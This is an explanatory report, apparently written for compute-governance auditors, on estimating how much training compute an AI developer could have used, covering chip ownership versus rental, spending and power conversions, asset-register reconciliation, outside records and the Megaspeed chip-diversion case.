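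Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it pays for the computing and records all of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that computing under these arrangements made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and counts it in the company's total. An auditor would still want to know whether Anthropic could have used the chips for a training run, because paying for chips doesn't necessarily mean controlling them.

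Published ownership figures don't follow this procedure. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership estimates use no strict legal or financial criteria and assign rented chips to the cloud company. The estimates can help an auditor find out who might hold the records, but the auditor can't treat the figure for Google or Oracle as the fleet of any one AI developer.

### Removing chips that appear in two lists

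The best evidence of how many chips exist and what type they are is the owner's records, while the contract best shows who could use them and when. An auditor can take the chip count from the owner's records, use the contract to assign the chips to a user, and then delete the matching entry from the user's list. Serial numbers make the match certain. Without them, the auditor can compare the site, chip model, quantity and delivery date.

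Intermediaries make double counting more likely. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Suppose a small cloud company owns 20,000 H100s, Microsoft rents them all, and a developer rents 12,000 of them from Microsoft. The three companies' lists add up to 52,000 chips, but only 20,000 exist, and 12,000 of those count toward the developer's total.

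Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which left roughly 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. From October, Google was due to rent about 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100s. If SpaceX added no chips in the meantime, that would leave SpaceXAI with about 840,000 H100-equivalents.

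The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic's contract also covers part of Colossus 2. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimates that part at about 95,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, they would be equal to around 240,000 H100s, leaving SpaceXAI with about 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what its parent owns.

Anthropic's agreement began in May 2026, so the Colossus 1 chips belong in SpaceXAI's perimeter in March and in Anthropic's in July. Both developers can count these chips in a ceiling for 2026, but not for the same days. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in SpaceX's filing that lets either side end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The agreement runs until 2029 but could end sooner, so the auditor should check that it was still in force during the period of the claim.

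When an auditor suspects but can't prove that two entries describe the same chips, keeping both is less risky than deleting one on a guess. Counting the same chips twice makes the ceiling too high, which may let an inflated claim through but won't lead to a false accusation or a false clearance.

### Converting rental spending into chips

If the cloud company won't provide its records, the auditor can estimate the number of rented chips from what the developer paid:

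number of chips = annual spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year. If the price is per H100-equivalent, the result is in H100-equivalents too.

Epoch AI used this formula for Anthropic at the end of 2024. *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Neither figure is the rate at which Anthropic was spending on 31 December 2024. Epoch AI drew a growth curve through both years and estimated that rate at $3.58 billion a year. For the price, it noted that one-year H100 rentals had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signed long contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Its bill may also have included other services, which would raise the effective price. Epoch AI settled on $1.95:

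$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's 90% range is 145,000 to 298,000. An auditor who needs a ceiling should use Epoch AI's upper limit for spending ($4.47 billion) and its lower limit for price ($1.51), which together give about 338,000. This is above the top of the 90% range because spending and price are unlikely to both be at those limits.

The auditor can calculate a ceiling in FLOP from chip-hours, without counting chips. At $1.95 an hour, the $2.5 billion that Anthropic spent in 2024 would have bought 1.28 billion H100-equivalent hours. At peak 8-bit throughput, those hours would provide at most 9.1 × 10^27 FLOP for all of Anthropic's work that year.

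The price is usually the weakest input. Google's contract with SpaceX can be used to test it because the contract gives both the fee and the number of chips. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, which would rent about 646,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour. The contract covers about 110,000 GPUs, or 280,000 H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells. In that case, the estimate would be 2.3 times too high because Google is paying around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Three-year rentals in August 2025 cost $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is also about $1.30 per H100-equivalent.

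GPU-hour prices fell in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that they had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. An auditor should therefore use the price in the developer's own contracts if possible. A market average can be badly wrong for a company with only a few very large suppliers.

Spending should also mean the cost of the computing used in the period, whether or not the developer has paid for it in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a financing arrangement in which Broadcom's notes pay Anthropic's chip rent and the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. An estimate based on cash payments could miss all the chips Anthropic rents this way.

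### Checking spending against power

Epoch AI made two estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, one from spending and one from electricity. OpenAI had disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a short delay for installation. It then divided the power by the amount each type of chip needs, including supporting equipment, which is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200.

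| End of year | From disclosed power | From reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 6%. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate, partly because it relies on a year-end rate inferred from annual totals while OpenAI's fleet was growing very quickly. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI directly disclosed its capacity at each year-end.

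Power figures can also be ambiguous about what they cover. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts most likely covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and everything else on site, the estimate of OpenAI's compute falls to just over a million H100-equivalents. The higher estimate closely matches the one based on spending, which is some evidence against the whole-site reading.

The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence that they count the whole fleet. Both methods measure the computing that OpenAI rents for itself, and both probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had another source of compute that it neither paid for nor included in its power figures, the estimates would still match.

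The estimates for Anthropic agree less closely. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million for the end of 2025 relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is a competitor and may be biased, so Epoch AI gives a wide range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, and applying that ratio to the spending-based estimate for OpenAI would give Anthropic about 690,000. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, or counts different costs in its accounts than OpenAI does.

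Evidence from individual sites supports the higher figure. Amazon's Project Rainier campus, which serves Anthropic, alone accounts for 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks a Mississippi site with about 200,000 probably serves Anthropic as well. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. A total of 690,000 would leave almost no room for those rented chips, so it is probably too low.

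### What the developer's disclosures cannot catch

All of these methods depend on the developer disclosing its affiliates, contracts, spending or power use. A count based on those disclosures will miss chips held by a company that the developer doesn't admit to controlling, and chips that a partner owns and uses to train a model for the developer. Compute bought with free cloud credits is also easy to miss, since there may be no payment from which to estimate the number of chips.

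Suppliers' public filings fill some of these gaps, but not reliably. In its annual report, Nvidia mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that bought a meaningful amount of cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company or say how many chips were involved, though Epoch AI thinks it is very likely OpenAI. capefearadvisors found a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave in a CoreWeave press release, but not in any of the company's filings with the US securities regulator.

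Some hardware is missing from the expected owner's records as well. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the rest may have gone to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. A developer using such chips would have a strong reason to leave them out of its disclosures, and Nvidia's sales records would list a different buyer. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 20,000 undisclosed H100s could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about six times the EU threshold.

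## Reconciling purchase records with the fixed-asset register

After deciding whose hardware counts, an auditor finds out how many chips each owner has. With access to the owner's books, the auditor can match the purchase documents with each other, trace every delivery into the fixed-asset register, and check whether the chips held at the start of the period, plus arrivals and minus departures, equal the chips held at the end. For leased equipment, the relevant books are usually the leasing company's.

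### Matching orders, deliveries and invoices

The first step is to compare each purchase order with the invoice and the delivery note, which lists what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improved Oversight of VHA's Nonexpendable Equipment Is Needed* (2025), an audit of US veterans' hospitals, describes a typical procedure. A warehouse worker checks the goods against the order and files a receiving report. Logistics staff compare that report with the invoice and the approved purchase request, then create a register entry with the manufacturer, model, serial number and value.

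An order for 200 racks may arrive in a dozen shipments over several months, so the auditor should match each shipment by product code, quantity and date. Matching only the totals can hide a late or missing shipment.

Purchase orders alone are a poor guide to what a company has. Epoch AI cites a report that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, but some of those orders were cancelled or delayed because of overheating. Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through server manufacturers and distributors. An auditor who searches invoices only for Nvidia's name will miss those chips, so it is better to search by product.

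Some equipment never goes through the purchasing department. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed computer equipment at veterans' hospitals in *Veterans Affairs* (2007). It found that staff in Indianapolis and San Diego had bought equipment with government purchase cards, and nobody had entered it in the inventory. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a server that a research team bought from its own budget or a test system on loan from a supplier. Expense accounts and warehouse receipts are good places to look for both.

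### Turning register entries into chips

The auditor then traces each delivery to an entry in the register. Accountants can choose how much equipment to treat as one asset, so a single entry may be a server, a rack or an entire cluster. If a company books each 72-GPU rack as one asset, 100 entries stand for 7,200 GPUs. Another company might book the same rack's computing hardware, network equipment and cooling as three separate assets. An auditor who assigned 72 GPUs to each of those entries would count 216 GPUs instead of 72.

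To avoid both mistakes, the auditor can use the suppliers' specifications to list how many chips each product contains. Only one entry per rack should carry the chip count. The auditor should also remove anything that isn't hardware. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), an audit of the US National Archives, found virtual machines in a hardware list. These are simulated computers, and several can run on one physical machine.

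Dividing an asset's recorded cost by the price of a chip is a less reliable way to count chips. IAS Plus' *IAS 16*, a summary of the international accounting standard for fixed assets, explains that this cost includes site preparation, delivery and handling. Suppose a company buys a rack of 72 GPUs for $3.6 million, or $50,000 per GPU, and pays another $400,000 for delivery and installation. Dividing the total of $4 million by $50,000 gives 80 GPUs, eight more than the rack contains.

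The same method undercounts chips at companies that design their own, such as Google and Amazon. PKF's *IAS 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* explains that, under the international standard, a company records a self-constructed asset at cost, on the same principles as one it buys. That cost includes manufacturing and payments to design partners, but not the profit the company could have made by selling the chip. If a company makes 10,000 chips for $8,000 each, the register value is $80 million. An auditor who divided this by a market price of $25,000 for a comparable chip would count only 3,200 chips.

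These companies also have no supplier's invoice for a finished accelerator. Epoch AI used disclosures from Broadcom, Google's design partner, to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, but an auditor inside the company should be able to get actual quantities. The best source is the record of finished boards or racks leaving the factory, since invoices for unfinished silicon also cover chips that later fail testing.

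### The stock equation

With every entry converted into chips, the auditor can apply a simple test:

opening stock + additions − disposals ± transfers = closing stock

Inspectors use the same equation for nuclear material. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a facility that holds only countable items should have a difference of zero. Any other result means an item is lost, diverted or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is inadequate. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* adds that facilities handling material in bulk should expect some difference, because their measurements are uncertain. Accelerators are countable, so even a difference of one chip should be explained.

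The auditor should run the test separately for each chip model, or 500 missing H100s could cancel out 500 extra A100s. Running the test in money as well as chip counts also helps, because an error in the count often shows up in the accounts. The two results can differ for legitimate reasons, such as a supplier's rebate that lowers the recorded cost without changing the number of chips.

Warranty replacements can make the register overcount GPUs. When a GPU fails, the supplier may take it back and send another for free. The value of the company's equipment stays the same, but one of the serial numbers changes. If staff register the new GPU and forget to remove the old one, the register lists a chip that the company no longer has.

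Spare parts may be missing from the register. The IFRS Foundation's international standard treats spare parts and stand-by equipment as fixed assets only if they meet its definition. Companies normally record the rest as inventory, in a different account. An auditor should include spare accelerators in the stock equation wherever the company records them, though they add nothing to the compute ceiling until someone installs them.

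Old equipment can make the ceiling too high or too low. GAO found 550 items at the Washington veterans' hospital that staff should have removed from the active inventory. Counting equipment like this makes the ceiling too high. A company may also still be using fully depreciated chips, which add to the ceiling even though their book value may be zero. The auditor should therefore use quantities and original cost, not book value, and check that the company hasn't deleted fully depreciated chips from the register while they were still running.

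### When the clock should start

A chip in a warehouse cannot train a model, so its contribution to the ceiling should start on its in-service date. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 H100s on 1 January, receives them on 1 April and puts them into service on 1 July. The choice of date makes a large difference to the ceiling for that year:

| Starting date | Days available | Ceiling at 16-bit peak |
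|---|---|---|
| Order, 1 January | 365 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Delivery, 1 April | 275 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| In service, 1 July | 184 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

An auditor who counted chip time from the order or delivery date would accept a claim of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on these chips at 16 bits, even though the chips could not have done that much computation.

Purchased chips can wait a long time before they are installed. In a podcast interview that Redmond (2025) reported, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he was short of power and of buildings ready for the chips, not chips, and that Microsoft could end up with chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The interview is evidence that a company can buy more chips than it has the capacity to use, but Nadella didn't say how many more.

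Even chips that have reached a data centre may not be ready for use. The Information reported that the first Blackwell racks overheated and had faulty connections between chips, which delayed the plans of customers including Microsoft. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its estimate of xAI's fleet by starting from the capacity operating at xAI's data centres instead of the company's purchases.

Before equipment is ready for use, a company can hold its cost in an account called construction in progress, where it doesn't depreciate. Under the international standard, depreciation starts when the equipment is available for use and continues until the company removes the equipment from its books, even if it sits idle (the standard's introduction is reproduced at prg.kz). US rules also start depreciation when equipment is ready for its intended use. Depreciation is therefore evidence that a chip was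 ready when depreciation began, but not that the chip was running afterward.

Chips recorded as construction in progress still belong in the stock equation, but the account may show only a total, such as "data centre, phase 2: $800 million". The auditor then has to take the number of chips from the delivery notes.

The recorded in-service date can also be too late. Finance staff may wait for a final invoice, or record one date for a whole building whose racks started work over several weeks. A company also has a reason to delay the date, because depreciation reduces its reported profit. If it spreads the cost of a $3.6 million rack evenly over six years, each month of delay postpones $50,000 of depreciation, or $3 million for 60 racks.

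If the register's in-service date is later than the chips' first use, the estimate of the most compute they could have supplied will be too low. This error is most dangerous when a developer claims to have stayed below a threshold. The auditor should compare the in-service date with records of the acceptance tests and the first jobs run on the chips. If those records are missing, the delivery date is a safe substitute, because the chips can't have been used before then.

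### A worked reconciliation

The following example covers an invented company from 1 January to 30 June. It values H100s at $35,000 each and GB200s at $50,000, including their share of the servers and networking.

| | H100s | GB200s | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 16,000 | 7,200 | 920.0 |
| Deliveries with matching documents | 0 | 10,800 | 540.0 |
| Warranty replacements received | 120 | 0 | 0.0 |
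| Failed chips returned | −120 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Sales | −2,000 | 0 | −70.0 |
| Transfers to a sister company | −800 | 0 | −28.0 |
| **Expected closing stock** | **13,200** | **18,000** | **1,362.0** |
| Register: equipment in service | 13,600 | 10,800 | 1,016.0 |
| Construction in progress | 0 | 4,320 | 216.0 |
| Sold chips still in the register | −400 | 0 | −14.0 |
| Chips delivered in June but registered in July | 0 | 1,728 | 86.4 |
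| **Corrected closing stock** | **13,200** | **16,848** | **1,304.4** |
| **Unexplained difference** | **0** | **1,152** | **57.6** |

The H100 counts match once the auditor removes 50 eight-GPU servers that the company had sold but not deleted from the register. At the end of June, the register was missing 2,880 GB200s. The company had received 1,728 of them, in 24 racks, just before the end of the month and registered them in July. The other 1,152, or 16 racks, are still unaccounted for.

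The dollar difference also matches the 16 racks, since 1,152 chips at $50,000 each cost $57.6 million. But comparing only dollar totals could have missed the racks, because the totals would have balanced if the company had wrongly recorded $57.6 million of building work as GPU assets.

A clean audit of the company's financial statements would be little reassurance either. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that level at 0.5% to 1% of total assets. For a company with $10 billion in assets, 1% is $100 million, so 16 missing racks might not matter to the auditors.

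To convert the difference into FLOP, the auditor needs to know how long the racks could have been running. Suppose the delivery notes show that the racks arrived on 2 April. They have no in-service date, so the auditor counts from the delivery date, which gives 90 days to the end of June. At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second each at 16 bits, the 1,152 chips could have done at most 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.5 × 10^25 at 8 bits.

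This would add only about 7% to the 16-bit ceiling of the chips already in service, if those ran for the same 90 days, so it would rarely change the conclusion about a claim for the company's largest run. But if the racks went to an undisclosed site or another developer, they could exceed the EU threshold by themselves in about 40 days at 16-bit peak.

The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as an unrecorded return to the supplier. The auditor should ask for the delivery address, the signed receipt and any credit note, and keep counting the 16 racks toward the compute ceiling until the company can show where they went.

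### How accurate equipment registers are

Government auditors regularly choose items from an equipment register and try to find them. Most of their results concern ordinary computers, medical devices or military equipment, so they are only a rough guide to a register of AI accelerators. The 2026 figures below come from GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026), which examined US Air Force equipment at contractors' sites. The results for New York State's IT department come from news coverage in MeriTalk, and those for the US Interior Department come from an older eWeek news article, *Department of Interior Computers Missing, Report Finds*.

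| Register | Recorded items tested | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Air Force, Arizona (GAO, 2026) | 53 | All found |
| Air Force, Florida (GAO, 2026) | 58 | 14 missing; the contractor had returned them all |
| Air Force, Texas (GAO, 2026) | 68 | 31 errors, including 11 missing items |
| Veterans' hospitals (VA Office of Inspector General, 2025) | 267 | 21 missing; 9% after weighting |
| Veterans Affairs headquarters (GAO, 2007) | 344 | 53 missing; 11% after weighting |
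| New York State IT department (MeriTalk) | 102 | Stockroom staff could not find 94 |
| Interior Department (eWeek) | 2,500 | About 18% missing |

The weighted percentages adjust for the auditors sampling some groups of items more heavily than others. The 2025 figure for veterans' hospitals is uncertain, and the inspector general preferred to report a minimum of 5%. New York's result is extreme partly because the sample covered only devices recorded as being in stockrooms.

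Registers of large, expensive AI racks are probably more accurate than registers of laptops, since a missing rack is hard to overlook. But some causes of error would affect both. The Air Force system behind the Florida and Texas results had no serial numbers, so officials could not tell which of several identical items a contractor had returned. A developer with thousands of identical racks would have the same problem. At the National Archives, more than 2,500 of over 25,000 records had no asset tag, and the NARA Office of Inspector General traced the poor data to a contractor's incomplete handover. An auditor should look closely at any register that has recently moved to a new system or changed hands in a merger.

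A company-wide average can also hide one very bad site. More than 97% of the Interior Department's missing computers belonged to one of its eight bureaus. Calculating an error rate for each data centre is therefore safer than calculating one for the whole company. Locations also need checking, because a wrong one could lead an auditor to assign chips to the wrong developer. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that about a third of the equipment it could account for was not at the location listed in the inventory.

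These tests mostly find equipment that is in the register but not on site, which makes a ceiling too high. Equipment missing from the register is more serious. GAO found such equipment by picking items it could see at the Air Force contractors' sites and looking for them in the records. It could not properly match 4 of 38 items in Florida or 27 of 36 in Texas. GAO did not choose the items at random, so the results do not give an error rate for either site, but they are a good reason to count the chips in the building before relying on a low ceiling.

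## Checking the register against records held by others

If a developer omits a whole cluster from its books, including the purchase order, invoice and register entry, its stock equation still balances. To find the cluster, an auditor needs records that someone else wrote. Suppliers, customs offices, tax authorities, lenders and landlords all keep such records, but not to measure training compute, and many give only a sum of money or an amount of power.

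| Record | What it identifies | Who can normally see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's shipment list | Chips | The chip maker and its direct customer | The final user, if an intermediary bought the chips |
| Server maker's shipment list | Servers, usually by serial number | The server maker and the buyer | Resale, and purchases through front companies |
| Customs declaration | A product category and its value, sometimes a quantity | Customs officers; the public sees mostly totals | Sales within a country, false descriptions |
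| Tax invoice | Buyer, seller and value | Both parties and the tax authority | Equipment on loan, chip type if the description is vague |
| Lender's collateral schedule | Anything from serial numbers to "all equipment" | Lender and borrower | Chips bought without a loan |
| Property-tax filing | Cost of equipment at an address | The owner and the local tax office | Exempt equipment, chip type |
| Power or floor-space contract | The most chips a site could hold | Landlord and tenant, sometimes lenders | Whether the chips are there |

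### Suppliers' shipment lists

The server maker's list is usually the best outside record, because an auditor can compare it with the register one server at a time. The auditor should get it directly from the maker, as financial auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a balance, so that the developer cannot edit it. The request should cover every company and address in the perimeter, not just the developer's name.

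Suppose a company's books list 18,000 GB200s, but its suppliers' lists show 19,440 shipped to companies in its group. The 1,440 missing from the books would fill 20 racks and could do at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits in 90 days, nearly three times the EU threshold. Checking the company's own books alone would not have revealed them.

A chip maker's list is harder to use because many of Nvidia's sales go through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. Nvidia's sales record may therefore trace a chip only as far as the server maker, and the auditor would then need the server maker's own list to trace it further.

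The dates won't match the register either. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, and that the chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. If a chip is on Nvidia's December list but missing from a developer's December register, it may still be in a server factory.

### Customs declarations

Importers have to declare the type and value of their goods. The full declarations would be very useful to an auditor, but customs offices normally keep them confidential and publish only totals by product code.

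The customs codes for GPUs are broad. According to *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a trade report, GPUs fall mainly under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180, but not all countries report at that level of detail. The report therefore uses the six-digit code 847330, which also covers many other computer parts. Complete servers usually come under a different heading, so a search for GPUs alone can miss chips that arrived installed in them.

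Published totals also give the value of chips instead of the number. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia imported more GPUs by value in the first four months of 2025 ($6.45 billion) than in all of 2024 ($4.88 billion). April's $2.74 billion is equivalent to about 55,000 GPUs at $50,000 each or 110,000 at $25,000. The total doesn't show who bought them, and a jump in imports isn't suspicious by itself in a country building a lot of data centres.

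Comparing both countries' records of the same trade is more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggled chips might appear in China's records but not Malaysia's because selling them isn't illegal within China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia does. Some of the gap could instead arise because the two countries classify the same server differently or disagree about where it came from.

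Records of individual shipments capture very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. An auditor who finds no record of a developer in shipment data therefore has very little evidence that the developer imported nothing.

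Customs records can also list a company other than the developer that owns the servers. If a distributor imports servers and sells them to a developer in the same country, the records show the distributor as the importer.

### Tax, loan and property records

In countries with value-added tax, the seller issues an invoice that names the buyer, and the buyer uses it to claim the tax back. This gives even a secretive developer a reason to declare its purchases. At a 20% rate, a company that hid a $3.6 million rack from its tax return would give up $720,000. A tax authority can compare the buyer's and seller's returns, but an outside auditor usually needs the developer's consent to see them. The United States has no value-added tax, but state sales-tax records can serve the same purpose, although many states exempt data-centre equipment.

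A company that borrows against its chips has to describe them to the lender. A careful lender will want serial numbers and locations, while another may accept "all equipment, now owned or later acquired", from which an auditor can learn almost nothing about quantity. A developer near a legal threshold has reason to list as much equipment as it can for its lender and as little as it can for its regulator. If the lender's schedule is longer than the regulator's list, the auditor should ask about every extra server. In the US, lenders usually register their claims in a public filing, so an auditor can at least find out which lenders to ask.

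Many US states tax business equipment as property, and owners report its cost to the local tax office, often grouped by year of purchase. These filings show how much was spent in each place, so they can reveal a site missing from the asset register. They are poor evidence of chip numbers, because $400 million of computer equipment could be 8,000 GB200s at $50,000 each or about 11,400 H100s at $35,000 each. Owners also have a reason to report a low value, and some data centres have negotiated exemptions.

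### Power and floor space

A landlord or electricity supplier knows how much power a tenant can draw, though it may not know what the tenant's machines are. An auditor can estimate the number of chips by dividing that power by the watts needed per chip, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI. Epoch AI used similar per-chip figures for the cloud company CoreWeave: 1,472 watts for an H100, which it worked out from CoreWeave's disclosures, and 2,080 watts for a B200.

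At those rates, a 68.4-megawatt contract could support about 46,000 H100s or 33,000 B200s. At the GB200's rating, the B200s would provide as much computing power as about 83,000 H100s. An auditor who doesn't know which chips are on site should assume the type with the most FLOP per watt on sale at the time, and should check whether the contract figure includes cooling.

Floor space is a looser limit than power. A rack of 72 B200s occupies roughly the same floor as a rack of 32 H100s, but needs about 150 kilowatts instead of 47. A hall with room for 1,000 racks might have enough power for only a third of them. Floor plans are mainly useful for finding rooms that the developer hasn't mentioned.

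### Inventories that governments require or have proposed

US export controls produce some of the most useful official records of accelerators, but the controls don't apply to chips that a US company buys and uses at home. That is a large gap, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Even for exports, the rules apply mainly at sale and shipment and rely heavily on buyers' end-use declarations, according to Tom's Hardware.

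In 2024 the US Commerce Department created an authorisation that lets approved overseas data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators that use it must report to the department on the chips they hold. These reports could be close to what an auditor wants, since they cover stock on hand and not just sales, but they are limited to approved operators and the department doesn't publish them.

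The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring exported advanced chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had been diverted, and the department could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. These measures would help with chips that disappear after delivery, but again only with exports.

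An earlier proposal did cover domestic hardware. In September 2024, under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies with computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. Reaching that limit would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or half as many at 8 bits. A cluster just below it could do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, almost eight times California's threshold and 78 times the EU's. The reports would therefore have helped to check the largest developers, but not the many smaller ones near the EU threshold.

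Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia had responded by setting up a task force to tighten its rules.

### Megaspeed: 136,000 GPUs imported, 86,000 found

The best public example of comparing outside records of the same chips is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg made the main comparison in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the key figures. From its founding to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

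That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI estimates that around 80% of these GPUs were Blackwells and that all of them together were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Running at their peak 8-bit rate for 90 days, they could do up to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

A gap between imports and a site count doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Nvidia may have visited before the last imports arrived. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the chips. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules.

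Other evidence made the innocent explanations harder to accept. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports were out of line with the capacity of its disclosed data centres. By Epoch AI's power figures, 136,000 GPUs would need about 200 megawatts if they were all H100s and 283 if they were all B200s. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a February 2026 memo from Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centers, to the banks behind a $2.8 billion credit line. The landlord told the banks that another company would take over the 68.4 megawatts reserved for Megaspeed at one site (the article also gives 64.8). That is about a third of the lower requirement, though Megaspeed had other sites. The memo also illustrates what lenders' records can offer, because it identified the tenant and the power but no chips.

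US export officials inspected a Malaysian site in late 2024. The same article says they reportedly found servers that should have been running but were still sealed in shipping crates. Megaspeed may have planned to send them elsewhere, or it may have bought more than it could install, as Microsoft's chief executive feared his company might. Either way, the import records would have overstated the computing Megaspeed could do at the time. By mid-2025, the company had stopped buying Nvidia hardware and dropped plans for another $3.2 billion of it.

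On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, for conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors added him to the case they had brought in March against people connected with the server maker Super Micro. They allege that Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, adds that Shao allegedly financed some of Megaspeed's purchases. An Associated Press story, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), called the charges the Trump administration's most definitive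 allegation yet that Megaspeed helped to smuggle chips.

These are allegations that no court has tested. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed itself is not one of the three defendants.

If the allegation about front companies is true, it weakens the comparison that exposed Megaspeed. The 136,000 GPUs are only the ones Megaspeed is known to have imported. Servers that someone else ordered for it could appear in suppliers' and customs records under another name, so the gap could be larger than 50,000. An auditor could have matched every supplier's list for Megaspeed with its register and still missed them. An auditor would have the best chance of finding such orders by checking who paid for the servers and where they went, because a front company can change the name on an order more easily than it can hide the source of the money.

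### World sales as a check

Each accelerator has one owner at a time, so the chips attributed to all owners can't exceed the number that manufacturers have sold. If the total is higher, someone has overstated their holdings or counted some chips twice. The total must count chips only by owner, because adding the chips developers rent to Epoch AI's ownership figures would count the same hardware twice.

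The check works best for one type of chip over a short period. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If buyers together claimed to have received a million TPUs from Broadcom that quarter, at least one claim would almost certainly be wrong.

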